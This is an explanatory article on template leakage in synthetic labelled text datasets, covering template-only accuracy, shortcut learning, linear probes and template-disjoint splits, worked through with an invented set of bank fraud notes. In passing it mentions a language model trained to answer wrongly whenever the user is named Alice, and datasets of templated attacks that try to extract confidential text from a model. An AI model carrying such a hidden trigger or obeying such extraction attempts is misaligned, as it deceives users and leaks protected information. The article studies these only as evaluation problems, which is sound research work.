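# Template leakage in synthetic text datasets and the leave-one-category-out test

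## How templated datasets are made and what a classifier may learn from them

A synthetic text dataset is a collection of examples that a program or a language model has produced for research. Many such datasets are used to train and test classifiers, programs that assign a label to a text, such as "fraud" or "no fraud", or "attack" or "harmless request". An easy way to build one is to write a few templates, which are fixed texts with blank slots, and fill the slots many times with different content. Template leakage occurs when a classifier gets information about the label from the identity or wording of the template, which raises its test score. The score then overstates how well the classifier would do on texts that don't come from those templates. Researchers often look for this problem with leave-one-category-out testing, in which they train the classifier on every category but one and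 test it on the one left out.

A classifier that scores 99% on templated data may have learned to use the facts in each text or to recognise the form of the template.

### Why researchers generate labelled text

Banks have many records of real financial crime but can seldom publish them, so *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), a study of software that helps staff sort anti-money-laundering alerts, mainly uses synthetic benchmarks. The makers of its main dataset fitted a statistical model to confidential records from one bank, Spar Nord, then sampled more than 16 million artificial transactions and 20,000 alerts from the model.

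Researchers sometimes generate text because little real material exists. *BEACON* (2025), a framework for analysing cybercrime, required detailed first-person accounts of such crimes. Few were available, so the researchers had two commercial language models write 1,500 of them.

For other subjects, text is plentiful but reliable labels are hard to get. Testing a detector of AI deception, for example, requires some transcripts that are certainly deceptive and some that are certainly honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers do not yet have them. One of their examples is a language model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice. It is unclear whether these answers should be labelled "deceptive", because the model is probably executing a trained response to a trigger without aiming to make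 Alice believe anything in particular.

Templates avoid the labelling work, because the designer chooses the label first and then produces text to match. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, made 1,400 worked solutions to arithmetic problems this way. Twelve template functions write the problems, draw the numbers from fixed lists and compute every intermediate result. For some copies, the program then swaps in a wrong result at a chosen step. The 900 copies with a planted error are labelled "corrupted" and the 500 untouched copies are labelled "clean", without a human annotator. Nobody can dispute whether a sum is wrong, so these labels are sound. A template that instructs a model to lie would produce labels just as easily, but Smith and colleagues' doubt would still apply to each one.

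Generating text from templates is an established practice. In *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) reviewed 449 papers on how well language-processing models generalise, and they list "templated natural language" among the kinds of data that researchers generate in full. Fully generated data of all kinds, not only templated text, accounted for 11% of the studies.

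### From template to labelled example

The clearest published picture of the mechanism comes from CheckList, a method for testing language software that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced. One of their templates reads:

> I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}.

Each word in braces is a slot with a list of possible words or phrases. The list for the first slot includes "didn't" and "can't say I", the second "love" and "like", and the third "food", "flight" and "service". The program takes every combination of one entry from each list (the Cartesian product), so these seven entries alone give 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences, from "I didn't love the food" to "I can't say I like the service". The label also comes from a fixed rule. A negated positive verb expresses a negative opinion, so all twelve sentences get the label "negative".

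Here the frame determines the label, whatever fills the slots. This isn't a problem in CheckList, because Ribeiro and colleagues use their templates only to test classifiers trained on other text. With these tests, they found that a commercial sentiment classifier failed 76.4% of the negation cases. But if a classifier had been trained on half of the twelve sentences, it could have labelled the other half correctly by matching the frame, without learning to handle negation.

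In the arithmetic data, the label depends on the content of a slot. The same problem appears once with the right intermediate result and again with a wrong one, so a classifier learns little about the label by recognising the problem. Datasets of attacks on language models are often closer to the CheckList sentence. *The Model's Tell* (2026) studies attempts to make a language model reveal confidential text in its context. Each positive example contains an instruction made by filling an attack template, and each negative example contains a benign query. A detector could tell the two apart by the attempt to extract the text or by the phrasing of the templates, which is presumably why the study also tests on templates absent from training.

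Examples written by a language model still follow a template, though less strictly. The prompt for each *BEACON* narrative has slots for one of 10 fraud types, one of 14 criminal tactics and one of 6 theories of behaviour. That makes 840 combinations for 1,500 narratives, an average of fewer than two narratives each. The researchers used models from two companies and varied other details at random to keep the style from becoming uniform. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (2024) supports their concern. It counted frequently recurring sequences of parts of speech in summaries by language models and by people. For film reviews, every model repeated such sequences more often than the human writers did. For medical evidence, the gap was small. 88.3% of model summaries contained at least one recurring sequence of six parts of speech, against 83.3% of human ones.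 Such repetition helps a classifier cheat only if it correlates with the label, which these counts don't measure.

### An invented dataset of bank case notes

Imagine a dataset of short notes like those a bank's fraud team might write after looking into a payment. It has four categories: romance scam, invoice redirection, mule account (an account that criminals use to pass stolen money along) and account takeover. Each category has six templates and each template has 50 fillings, which gives 4 × 6 × 50 = 1,200 notes. Each note is labelled by whether its facts support a finding of fraud.

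One of the six templates for invoice redirection might be:

> {CUSTOMER} paid {AMOUNT} to new bank details that came by {CHANNEL}. On its usual number, the supplier {REPLY}.

With its slots filled:

> Harlow Joinery paid £8,400 to new bank details that came by email. On its usual number, the supplier denied changing its account.

The label is "fraud". Had the supplier confirmed its new account, the label would have been "not fraud" with every other word unchanged. One of the templates for account takeover might be:

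> New {DEVICE} logged in to the account of {CUSTOMER} at {TIME} and sent {AMOUNT}. The customer {STATEMENT}.

With its slots filled:

> New tablet logged in to the account of R. Meyer at 02:14 and sent £1,150. The customer confirmed owning the tablet and making the payment.

This one is labeled "not fraud". The designer intends a single slot in each template to determine the label, {REPLY} in one and {STATEMENT} in the other. The content of that slot is called the evidence. The customer's name, the amount and the hour add variety.

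With ten customers, ten amounts, two channels and four replies, the invoice template could produce 800 different notes, of which the dataset uses 50. Whoever draws the sample decides how many of the 50 contain a denial. If most of them do, a classifier can learn to predict fraud from the phrase "new bank details" without using the supplier's reply.

A category, often called a typology in writing on financial crime, is a kind of case within the dataset. It should contain both positive and negative examples where possible. The "invoice redirection" category here covers suspected cases, and some of its 300 notes record that the payment was cleared. Real compliance work sorts cases in a similar way. *Co-Investigator AI* (2025) describes a system that drafts suspicious activity reports and ranks the likely crime types, including romance scams, money mule schemes and identity theft. Real investigations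 often involve several of these at once, so the categories overlap more than in the invented notes. Some published synthetic data is also organised by typology. *Tide* (van den Beukel, Rožanec and Varbanescu, 2026) presents a generator of artificial bank transactions, which produces networks of payments without text. It includes five laundering typologies, such as the front business that deposits cash and immediately sends it abroad, and the U-turn, in which money travels through intermediaries and returns to accounts linked to its sender.

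### Classifiers, probes and their scores

The classifier may be a language model that takes in the note and outputs a label. It may also be something much smaller that sits on top of one. As a language model processes a text, it computes a long list of numbers at each layer for each token (a word or piece of a word), and these lists are its hidden states. A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train on the hidden states while leaving the language model itself alone. In simplified form its output is

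$$\hat{y} = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{a} + b)$$

where $\mathbf{a}$ is the hidden state, $\mathbf{w}$ holds one learned weight for each of its numbers, $b$ is a learned constant and $\sigma$ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. Goel and colleagues trained such probes to tell corrupted arithmetic from clean. In Llama-3.1-8B, one of their models, each hidden state has 4,096 numbers, and they fitted a separate probe at every layer and kept the best.

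They chose a linear classifier because it can succeed only if a weighted sum of the hidden state separates the two groups, which rules out elaborate decision boundaries. The classifier can still rely on the templates, because a model's hidden states also encode the wording of its input, and a weighted sum can pick up wording as readily as facts.

Researchers test a classifier on examples they set aside before training. A random split chooses these examples without regard to their template or category. If 960 of the 1,200 bank notes go to training and 240 to testing, each template has on average 40 notes in the training set and 10 in the test set. Almost every test note then closely matches dozens of training notes, with a different name or amount. Goel and colleagues see the same risk in their main evaluation, which balances the labels across five parts of the data but lets solutions to the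 same problem appear in both the training and test sets. They also ran stricter splits.

Accuracy, the share of correct labels, depends on where one draws the line between "fraud" and "not fraud". Studies of probes therefore tend to report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one:

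$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr[s(x^+) > s(x^-)]$$

Suppose three fraudulent notes score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two innocent ones score 0.6 and 0.2. Pairing each fraudulent note with each innocent one gives six pairs. The fraudulent note scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. For every model tested, Goel and colleagues' probe detected a planted error with an AUROC of at least 0.98. The same probe scored between 0.47 and 0.53 at predicting whether that error would make the model's final answer wrong. A high AUROC on one label therefore does not show that a probe can predict a similar label.

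### Form without facts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in a dataset but isn't the evidence for it. A well-known example, which doesn't involve templates, comes from the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset. The dataset consists of sentence pairs, and the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The first sentence, the premise, should be necessary for this. Yet *GrASP* (2021) recounts that a simple text classifier labelled 67.0% of the examples correctly using only the word choice in the second sentence. Always guessing the most common label would have got 34.3%.

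*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that correctly answered "France" to "Where is Paris located?" but also answered "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsensical question with the same grammatical pattern. This example alone is weak evidence, since the word "Paris" might prompt "France" in any sentence, but a controlled experiment addresses that objection. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on pairs such as a place and its country, and gave each type of relation its own grammatical pattern. The largest model scored 0.94 when completing pairs in their usual pattern, but 0.40 when the pairs were put into a pattern from a different domain, such as musical or literary genre. It scored 0.93 when the researchers replaced key words with their antonyms but kept the usual pattern.

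Random words in the same pattern lowered the score to 0.13, so form did not override everything, and the Paris question is an extreme case. The design also encouraged the models to rely on form, because Shaib and colleagues kept every wording deliberately neutral (one thing "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" another). The pattern was then nearly the only sign of which relation was meant. The experiment is therefore good evidence that models learn a pattern when it is informative, but weaker evidence that they prefer it to facts stated just as plainly.

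The bank notes state the facts plainly, but a high score doesn't show that a classifier uses them. Suppose a classifier gets 238 of the 240 test notes right, a little over 99%. Its output may depend on whether the supplier denied changing its account. If nearly all the fillings of each template share a label, its output may equally depend on the phrase "new bank details" and not on the reply. Two classifiers that differ in this way can produce the same 240 answers on a random split. They would give different answers to a note that keeps the invoice template and changes only the reply, from a denial to a confirmation, but a dataset of this kind has hardly any such notes to put in the test set.

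## How a template comes to predict the label

How much a classifier can gain by recognising templates depends on how the labels are spread over them. Imagine a classifier for the bank notes that receives only the number of the template, from 1 to 24, and none of the text. It does best by giving each note the label that is more common for its template. Its accuracy is then

$$A = \sum_t P(t)\,\max\{P(y=1\mid t),\;P(y=0\mid t)\}$$

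where $P(t)$ is the share of notes that come from template $t$, $y=1$ means "fraud" and $y=0$ means "not fraud". $A$ is the template-only accuracy, the best score that template identity alone can give.

Every template supplies 50 of the 1,200 notes, so $A$ is the average, over the 24 templates, of the more common label's share. Suppose half of all notes are fraudulent. If the designer wrote 12 templates for fraud and 12 for innocent payments, that share is always 1 and $A$ is 100%. If 12 templates produce fraud in 40 of their 50 notes and the other 12 in only 10 of 50, $A$ is 80%. If every template has 25 notes of each kind, $A$ is 50%, the same as chance. Even if only half the templates are one-sided and the rest are evenly mixed, $A$ is 75%.

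The AUROC behaves similarly. In the 80/20 case, a random fraudulent note comes from a mostly fraudulent template with probability 0.8, and a random innocent note comes from a mostly innocent one with probability 0.8. The fraudulent note therefore ranks higher in 64% of pairs and ties in 32%. Counting a tie as half a win gives an AUROC of 0.80.

A high $A$ means little until one compares it with the accuracy of always guessing the more common label. If all 24 templates produce fraud in 80% of their notes, $A$ is 80%, but so is the accuracy of answering "fraud" every time, and the template adds nothing. Shaib and colleagues build this comparison into their definition of a spurious link between a template and a subject area: the template must be much more frequent within that area than in the data as a whole. With a label in place of the subject area, Bayes' rule gives

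$$\frac{P(t\mid y)}{P(t)} = \frac{P(y\mid t)}{P(y)}$$

For a mostly fraudulent template in the balanced 80/20 data, the ratio for "fraud" is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. When every template is 80% fraudulent, the ratio is 0.8/0.8 = 1.

The same arithmetic applies to groups other than templates. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe a program that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, and could predict pneumonia fairly well by combining this with each hospital's pneumonia rate. The hospital corresponds to the template, and its pneumonia rate to $P(y=1\mid t)$.

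### When the test set repeats the training templates

The program had no pneumonia rate for a new hospital, so recognising hospitals stopped helping. Similarly, template leakage requires that a template both predict the label and appear in the training and test data. People often confuse these two conditions or check only one.

Take a lookup classifier, which stores the more common training label for each template and repeats it at test time. For a template that was absent from training it has no entry and must guess, which is right half the time if the classes are balanced. If a share $u$ of the test notes comes from such unseen templates, its accuracy is

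$$(1-u)\,A + 0.5\,u$$

Suppose every template has one label only, and 60 of the 240 test notes come from unseen templates. Then $u$ is 0.25 and the accuracy is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 87.5%. Other cases follow in the same way:

| Labels within each template | No unseen templates | A quarter of test notes from unseen templates | All test notes from unseen templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label only | 100% | 87.5% | 50% |
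| 80/20 | 80% | 72.5% | 50% |
| 50/50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A random split leaves the bank notes in the first column of results. For a template to be missing from the training data, all 50 of its fillings would have to land among the 240 test notes. The first lands there with probability 0.2 and each later one with a slightly lower probability, so the chance is below $0.2^{50}$, or about $10^{-35}$. $u$ is therefore effectively zero unless the designer assigns whole templates to one side of the split.

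With fewer fillings per template, a random split leaves more templates out of training. If each template had only two, about a fifth of the test notes would come from templates absent from training, because the other note from the same template has a 20% chance of also being in the test set. The *BEACON* narratives average fewer than two per combination of slots, so a random split puts many combinations entirely in training or entirely in the test set, although two combinations may differ in only one slot.

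When each template has exactly 25 fraudulent and 25 innocent notes, a lookup classifier scores roughly 39% on a random split, well below chance. If a template's training notes include more than their share of fraud, its test notes must include less, so the label stored for that template tends to be wrong on them.

Text not generated from templates can also meet both conditions. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, audited a widely used corpus of 21,417 genuine and 23,481 fake news articles. Under a plain random split, 19.4% of the test articles also occurred word for word in the training data, so a classifier can label them by memorizing the training articles.

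### A generator with adjustable leakage

In most datasets nobody knows how much label information the templates carry. In *Generating Synthetic Text Data to Evaluate Causal Inference Methods*, Wood-Doughty, Shpitser and Dredze (2021) describe a generator that lets the user set that amount. They wanted to test methods that estimate causes and effects from text, which requires data where a hidden variable influences the wording by a known amount. Their motivating example is a patient's socioeconomic status, which may affect how a doctor writes clinical notes.

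The generator has 60 templates, each of which joins a subject such as "the person" to the start of a verb phrase such as "was known for". A small language model, DistilGPT-2, continues the sentence. The generator ranks the templates separately for each of the two values of the hidden variable. A parameter $\tau$ controls how much the two rankings disagree, from 0 (identical) to 1 (exactly reversed). A parameter $\delta$ controls how much more likely the generator is to choose templates near the top of a ranking. If either parameter is 0, template choice carries no information about the variable. A separate pair of parameters controls word choice in the continuation in the same way.

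With the word parameters at zero, only the choice of template can reveal the variable. At $\delta$ = 0.7 and $\tau$ = 0.45, a classifier that counts words and ignores their order predicted the variable correctly for 62% of test texts, where guessing would give about 50%. Wood-Doughty and colleagues used 1,000 test texts, so sampling error is only about 1.5 percentage points. In two other datasets with the same weak word effects, increasing $\tau$ for the templates from 0.15 to 0.45 raised accuracy from 54% to 64%. These figures are probably lower than the accuracy possible from knowing the template alone, since a classifier that counts words may not recognise every template.

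The effects of templates and words don't add up. In one comparison, strengthening the word effect with everything else unchanged lowered accuracy from 85% to 79%. Wood-Doughty and colleagues suggest that the language model tends to produce grammatical sentences, which makes the favoured words unlikely in some templates.

### How the label gets into the wording

Outside such experiments, templates usually become informative about the label by accident, most directly when designers write separate templates for each class, as with the attack templates and benign queries in *The Model's Tell*. Separate templates are sometimes appropriate. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes classifiers trained mostly on synthetic communications, which a program assembles from openings, closings and a body written for a particular type of act. If the label is the type of act, the wording of the body is legitimate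 evidence, and the researchers rewrite templates that read as a different act. In the bank notes, however, the label is supposed to depend on what the supplier or customer replied, so the rest of the frame should carry no information about it.

Different templates can also share a phrase. If every fraud template opens with "Alert raised on", a classifier can recognize that opening even in a fraud template that was absent from training, so the formula with $u$ underestimates what it can score without the evidence. Verma's corpus has a similar cue. The genuine articles all come from Reuters and typically open with a city and the agency's name. The name appears in 99.2% of genuine articles and 0.04% of fake ones, so a rule that checks only for the name would label about 99.6% of the corpus correctly.

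Deleting the obvious cue may not help much. When Verma removed the agency's name, the topic field attached to each article, and the duplicates, the classifier's F1 fell only from 0.9935 to 0.9814. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of "fake" labels that are right with the share of fake articles the classifier finds. It was still 0.926 after Verma removed the 1,000 single words with the largest weights. Verma attributes the remaining performance to small traces of house style across the vocabulary. The scores can't prove that, because publisher and truthfulness coincide in this corpus, but they show that the classifier could score almost as high without the agency's name.

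Slot fillers can also predict the label. If the generating program draws larger amounts for fraudulent bank notes, the {AMOUNT} slot is informative even when every template is split evenly between the labels. A customer name that occurs only in fraudulent notes is informative too. *When Symbol Names Should Not Matter* (2026) prevents this in its artificial tasks by making the label depend on which positions in a string hold the same symbol. The test strings use symbols that never occur in training, so memorising symbols doesn't help. A dataset designer could likewise test on customer names that never occur in training. This is harder to do for the evidence slot, because its words are supposed to affect the label.

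Length can reveal the label within a single template. If the {REPLY} slot holds either "confirmed it" or "denied changing its account", the fraudulent notes are two words longer. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, also lists sentence count, capitalisation, punctuation density, average word length and the share of very common words. Verma's two classes average 437 and 396 tokens, a gap that would probably be a weak cue by itself. Researchers can directly measure how well a classifier does on such features alone.

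### When the text contains the name of its label

Designers who ask a language model for examples usually put the label in the prompt, and the model may repeat it in the text. Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2026), in *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?*, checked how often this happens. They had six language models write texts for 64 categories of assistive technology, with names such as "Cochlear Implants". Half of their 165 real training patents contained at least one of the 64 names, compared with 79% to 91% of the synthetic texts, depending on the model. On average, each name appeared in 1.05% of real documents and 2.0% to 2.7% of synthetic ones.

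Adding synthetic texts to the 165 real patents raised a classifier's F1 on real test patents from 0.120 to 0.702. Repeated label names account for little of this overall gain. Many of the real test patents presumably contain label names too, so if the repetition explained the gain, the categories whose names the synthetic texts overuse most should have improved most. But for the six models, the correlation between overuse and improvement lay between −0.14 and +0.09. Yousefiramandi and Cooney then replaced every label name with a neutral marker in both training and test texts. F1 fell from 0.702 to 0.654 with the synthetic texts and from 0.120 to 0.109 without them, so the gain shrank from 0.582 to 0.545.

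But most of that gain comes from the size of the training set. When Yousefiramandi and Cooney repeated the 165 real patents until the training set was as large as the augmented one, F1 reached 0.678. F1 with the synthetic texts was only 0.024 higher, which is half of the 0.048 lost by masking the label names. Finding out whether label names explain that small advantage would require running the repetition test with the names masked.

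They also removed the category names from the instructions and generated the texts again. The first classifier kept 86% of its F1. The F1 of a second one, ModernBERT, at first fell from 0.622 to 0.029, but the researchers traced most of the drop to a numerical problem in the training software. When they avoided that problem, F1 was 0.417. The prompts still included real patents from the right category, so the models could pick up its typical vocabulary without seeing its name.

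### Templates in freely written text

*Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* uses the term "syntactic template" for a recurring sequence of parts of speech. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" follow the same template, although they share almost no words. For film reviews, an average of 95% of model summaries contained a template six parts of speech long, compared with 38% of human texts. When OLMo-7B was given prompts written for producing synthetic training data, 99.1% of its outputs contained such a template, compared with 82.6% when it continued samples of its ordinary training text.

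Making the model's choice of words more random did almost nothing to fix this in the film summaries, where the rate stayed between about 96% and 98% across the settings tested.

Such patterns can reveal the label when one model writes the positive examples and the negative ones come from people or another model. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* reports that these patterns can distinguish between models and tasks, so a classifier could learn to detect who wrote a note rather than whether it describes fraud. Separate prompts for the two classes might have the same effect.

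The fine-tuning data of Shaib and colleagues tied each type of relation to its own grammatical pattern, so the template-only accuracy for naming the relation was 100%. The smaller models, like the largest, did much worse when a pair appeared in another domain's pattern. The score fell from 0.93 to 0.42 in the model with 1 billion parameters and from 0.92 to 0.51 in the one with 7 billion. When Shaib and colleagues kept the meaning but rewrote the sentence in a new structure, the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, scored 0.84, compared with 0.53 for the smallest. A larger model may therefore handle a new sentence structure better but still do much worse when a familiar template appears with a pair from another domain.

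### Why training favours the template over the evidence

Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the basic problem with pictures of stars and moons. In their training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A simple neural network easily classified new images with the same placement. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned location rather than shape. Both features predicted the label equally well in the training images, so the network had no way to determine from them that the researchers meant shape.

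If each bank template has a single label, the classifier is in the same position. A rule based on the template and a rule based on the reply both make no errors in training, so reducing errors doesn't favor the reply. But if the labels within each template are split 80/20, the template rule is wrong on a fifth of the notes, while the reply rule is never wrong if the labels are clean, so one might expect the classifier to learn the reply rule.

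A classifier may learn the template instead of the evidence, because the template is easier to learn. The template's fixed phrases appear unchanged in every filling, and a weighted sum can detect them. The evidence is harder to learn because the same word can point to different labels. In the invoice template, "confirmed" indicates that the payment is legitimate, but a romance-scam note might record that the customer "confirmed sending money to a man she had never met". A classifier has to combine several words to get both right.

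*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes how reliably a feature indicates the label (its predictivity) from how easily a model can extract it (its availability). The experiments used generated data with two features. The intended feature indicated the label correctly 90% of the time. The shortcut was less reliable but had a larger scale in the input, which made it more available. When the difference in scale was large enough, neural networks relied mainly on the shortcut, and deeper networks were more biased towards it.

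Linear models showed little of this bias, but I don't think that result gives much reassurance about linear probes here, for two reasons.

Hermann and colleagues measure bias relative to the best possible classifier for the training data. When the template predicts the label perfectly, that classifier can use the template too. A probe also takes its input from a deep nonlinear network, whose hidden states may already make the template more available than the evidence.

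There is also a purely linear mechanism. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analyse linear networks trained on data that fall into clusters. Suppose 90% of notes follow the template cue and 10% go against it, with both labels equally common. That gives two large clusters with 45% of the notes each and two small ones with 5% each. In the simplest case, where the cluster centres lie at right angles to each other and at distance 1 from the origin, the direction of a cluster with share $\pi$ has

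$$\lambda = v + \pi, \qquad |w| = \frac{\pi}{v+\pi}$$

where $v$ is the average variance within clusters, $\lambda$ sets how fast the network learns that direction, and $|w|$ is the size of its final weight. With $v$ = 1, the final weight is 0.31 for a large cluster and 0.05 for a small one, so the output depends mostly on the direction that the cue dominates. Lim and colleagues find that this preference can survive a common remedy, which penalises a network for overly confident outputs.

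Notes from one template differ only in their slots, so $v$ may be small in templated data. With $v$ = 0.001, both final weights are close to 1, but the network learns the large cluster's direction almost nine times as fast. By this account, the template would dominate early in training but lose its advantage if training went on long enough. It is uncertain how far this applies to probes on text. The derivation assumes unlimited data and a squared-error loss, and Lim and colleagues' experiments on realistic data used images.

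## Keeping each template on one side of the split

To remove the advantage of recognising templates, researchers use a template-disjoint split, in which no template appears in both the training and the test data. The procedure has four steps:

1. Attach an identifier for its template to every example.
2. Divide the templates into groups (folds), so that all examples from one template go to the same fold.
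3. Train the classifier on all folds but one and test it on the fold left out.
4. Repeat step 3 until each fold has served as the test set, then average the scores.

Six folds suit the bank notes. Each fold holds out one template from each of the four categories, so the classifier trains on 20 templates (1,000 notes) and is tested on the other four (200 notes). Every category stays in the training data. If each template has only one label, the designer must also check that every fold contains both labels, because AUROC is undefined when all the test notes are fraudulent.

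Tuning also needs templates that were kept out of training. A researcher who chooses a probe's layer by its score on notes from the training templates may choose the layer that best encodes those templates.

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) recommends assigning examples to folds by a stable hash of whatever they share, such as a prompt or a court. A hash is a fixed calculation on an identifier, so a template stays on the same side of the split when the dataset grows. Reshuffling the larger dataset with the same random seed would silently reassign examples.

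### History: two early re-splits

Keeping each template on one side of the split is an older idea than current language models. Text-to-SQL systems translate English questions into SQL, a language for querying databases. In *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology*, Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2018) pointed out that the usual splits let the same query appear on both sides, although each question-query pair stayed on one. For example, asking which states border Texas and which border Massachusetts takes the same query with a different state name. In *Advising*, their dataset of students' questions about courses, 4,570 questions reduce to 211 distinct queries once variables replace the names and numbers.

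They proposed splitting by query instead. They replaced the names and numbers in each query with variables, grouped the queries that were then identical, and put each group, with all its questions, in only one of the training, development or test sets.

They also built a baseline that works much like the lookup classifier. It collects query templates from the training set. For a new question, a neural network chooses one template and marks the words that should fill its slots. This system can only produce queries whose templates it has stored, so it fails completely on the query split. Yet on the older question split, it was competitive with earlier systems on several datasets. The best systems of the time did very well on the question split but poorly on the query split.

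Finegan-Dollak and colleagues wanted to keep the question split. It measures whether a system can handle new phrasings of known queries, which may be enough if the dataset covers everything users will ask.

In *Sanitizing Synthetic Training Data Generation for Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs*, Linjordet and Balog (2020) applied the same idea to data that a program had generated from templates. The dataset, DBNQA, pairs 894,499 questions with formal queries to a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between entities. One template produces questions about whether a company is in a particular industry, such as "Is robot comics in the publishing industry?"

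They trained three translation networks on a random split, then trained them again with about a fifth of the main group of templates held out. In the second case they tested each network on new examples from its training templates and on examples from the held-out ones. The scores are BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how far the output overlaps with the correct query:

| Network | Random split | Re-split: familiar templates | Re-split: held-out templates |
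|---|---|---|---|
| No attention | 62.52 | 64.96 | 41.12 |
| Global attention | 79.22 | 85.08 | 54.39 |
| Local attention | 80.53 | 84.67 | 54.55 |

The last two columns are the better comparison because they come from the same trained network. The drop between them is 24 to 31 points. A wrong query can share most of its keywords with the correct one, so a BLEU of 54 doesn't mean that 54% of the queries were right. The networks did carry something over to new templates, though, since both networks with attention also improved on the held-out templates as the training data grew from an eighth to the full set.

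Even the held-out templates may have partly resembled those in the training data. Most of DBNQA's templates come from an earlier set of 5,000 questions, which was generated from 38 query patterns. Holding out a fifth of those questions probably leaves nearly every pattern in the training data.

### Recovering templates without a record

The easiest solution is to store the template's identifier when the program generates the example. DBNQA had no such record, so Linjordet and Balog wrote rules to match examples to templates. An example matched a template if its wording was the same everywhere except at the slots and its query used the template's relations in the same order. They call the result "inevitably somewhat uncertain".

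Without a list of templates, one can mask the slot values and group the texts that become identical. The hard part is deciding how much to mask. *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (2025) masks table and column names as well as values, because masking values alone let queries with the same structure fall on both sides of the split. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues report that the 80,654 questions in WikiSQL, a large generated dataset, correspond to 77,840 distinct queries if one masks only the values. A split by query is then almost a random split. If one also masks table and column names, only 488 patterns remain, and one of them covers more than half the dataset.

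With the bank notes, masking too little can push the score below chance. If the program masks the customer, the amount and the channel but not the reply, it will treat the invoice template as several templates, including one in which the supplier denies changing its account and one in which the supplier confirms it. If the denials go to training and the confirmations to the test set, a classifier that has learned to predict fraud from "new bank details" will get all these test notes wrong. The program should therefore also mask the evidence slot, which contains the reply.

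Masking also misses templates that express the same thing in different words. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues had to find such cases by hand. In ATIS, a set of flight-booking questions, they identified 141 groups of equivalent queries, which affected 380 queries in all.

Clustering by similarity can catch some rewording, but it needs a threshold. Yousefiramandi and Cooney removed synthetic patents whose word-weight vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with a real validation or test document. This deleted 0.3% to 0.8% of the synthetic texts from each model. That threshold suits a search for near-copies, but it would miss many texts made from the same template. If we change the two-word name, the amount and the channel in the note about Harlow Joinery, the cosine similarity between the old and new notes is 20/24, or 0.83, using plain word counts. A threshold low enough to group these two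 notes might also group notes from different templates that share a stock opening.

Some clustering programs don't keep to the threshold the user sets. *Refnd* (2026), which presents a splitting method and tests it on short antimicrobial proteins, reports this problem with MMseqs2. In one random split, 1,494 test sequences closely resembled training data and 231 did not. A neural network clearly beat a linear model on random splits, but the linear model did slightly better on average under *Refnd*'s split. Leakage can therefore mislead researchers about which model to use, as well as about how good it is.

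If a catalogue of templates exists, one can match each example to the nearest entry. In *A Template Is All You Meme*, Bates, Christensen and colleagues (2023) did this for memes, pictures that people reuse with new captions. They compared each meme with 5,220 known templates and treated the meme as a one-off if the nearest template was too far away. When they checked the nearest matches by hand without this distance limit, between 16.8% and 49.9% of the pairs were unrelated, depending on the dataset.

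When it is unclear whether two texts share a template, it is safer to group them together. Joining two unrelated templates leaves fewer groups to split but doesn't cause leakage, while separating two fillings of the same template can put them on opposite sides of the split.

Another simple check is to list the three-word sequences that are much more common under one label than the other. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* describes a collection of creative writing in which a moderator bot's standard message survived both deduplication and balancing by length, though such a list would have revealed it.

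### How far scores fall in newer studies

Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates*, tested a system that writes plain-English explanations of mathematical proofs about financial compliance workflows. A second network tries to reconstruct the proof certificate from each explanation. The explanation counts as sound if the reconstruction contains no wrong fact. The training explanations came from 48 templates, four for each of 12 categories. With all the templates in training, 90.0% of explanations were sound. When the system was trained on three templates per category and tested on the fourth, rotating through all four, an average of 82.4% were sound.

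They conclude that the system learned more than its templates, which seems right because it kept most of its performance. But the result is weaker evidence about classifiers than it looks, because the templates supply the wording of the explanations, while the system's input is a certificate with no template in it. Some of the 7.6-point drop may also come from training on less varied explanations. The drops by category range from 3 to 11 points, but with 35 test certificates per category in the main evaluation, differences of that size could easily be noise.

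*Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026) covers a task closer to the bank notes, sorting short purchase descriptions into categories. In all 24 comparisons of trained word-based models, a random split gave higher accuracy than a split that kept identical descriptions together, by 0.8 to 8.6 points. Keeping identical descriptions together also lowered the accuracy of DistilBERT, a small language model, from 43.8% to 40.4% on one dataset and from 87.1% to 83.0% on another. These gaps probably understate the effect of leakage, because near-duplicates and brand names could still appear on both sides. On the first dataset, a split by supplier gave only 32.6%.

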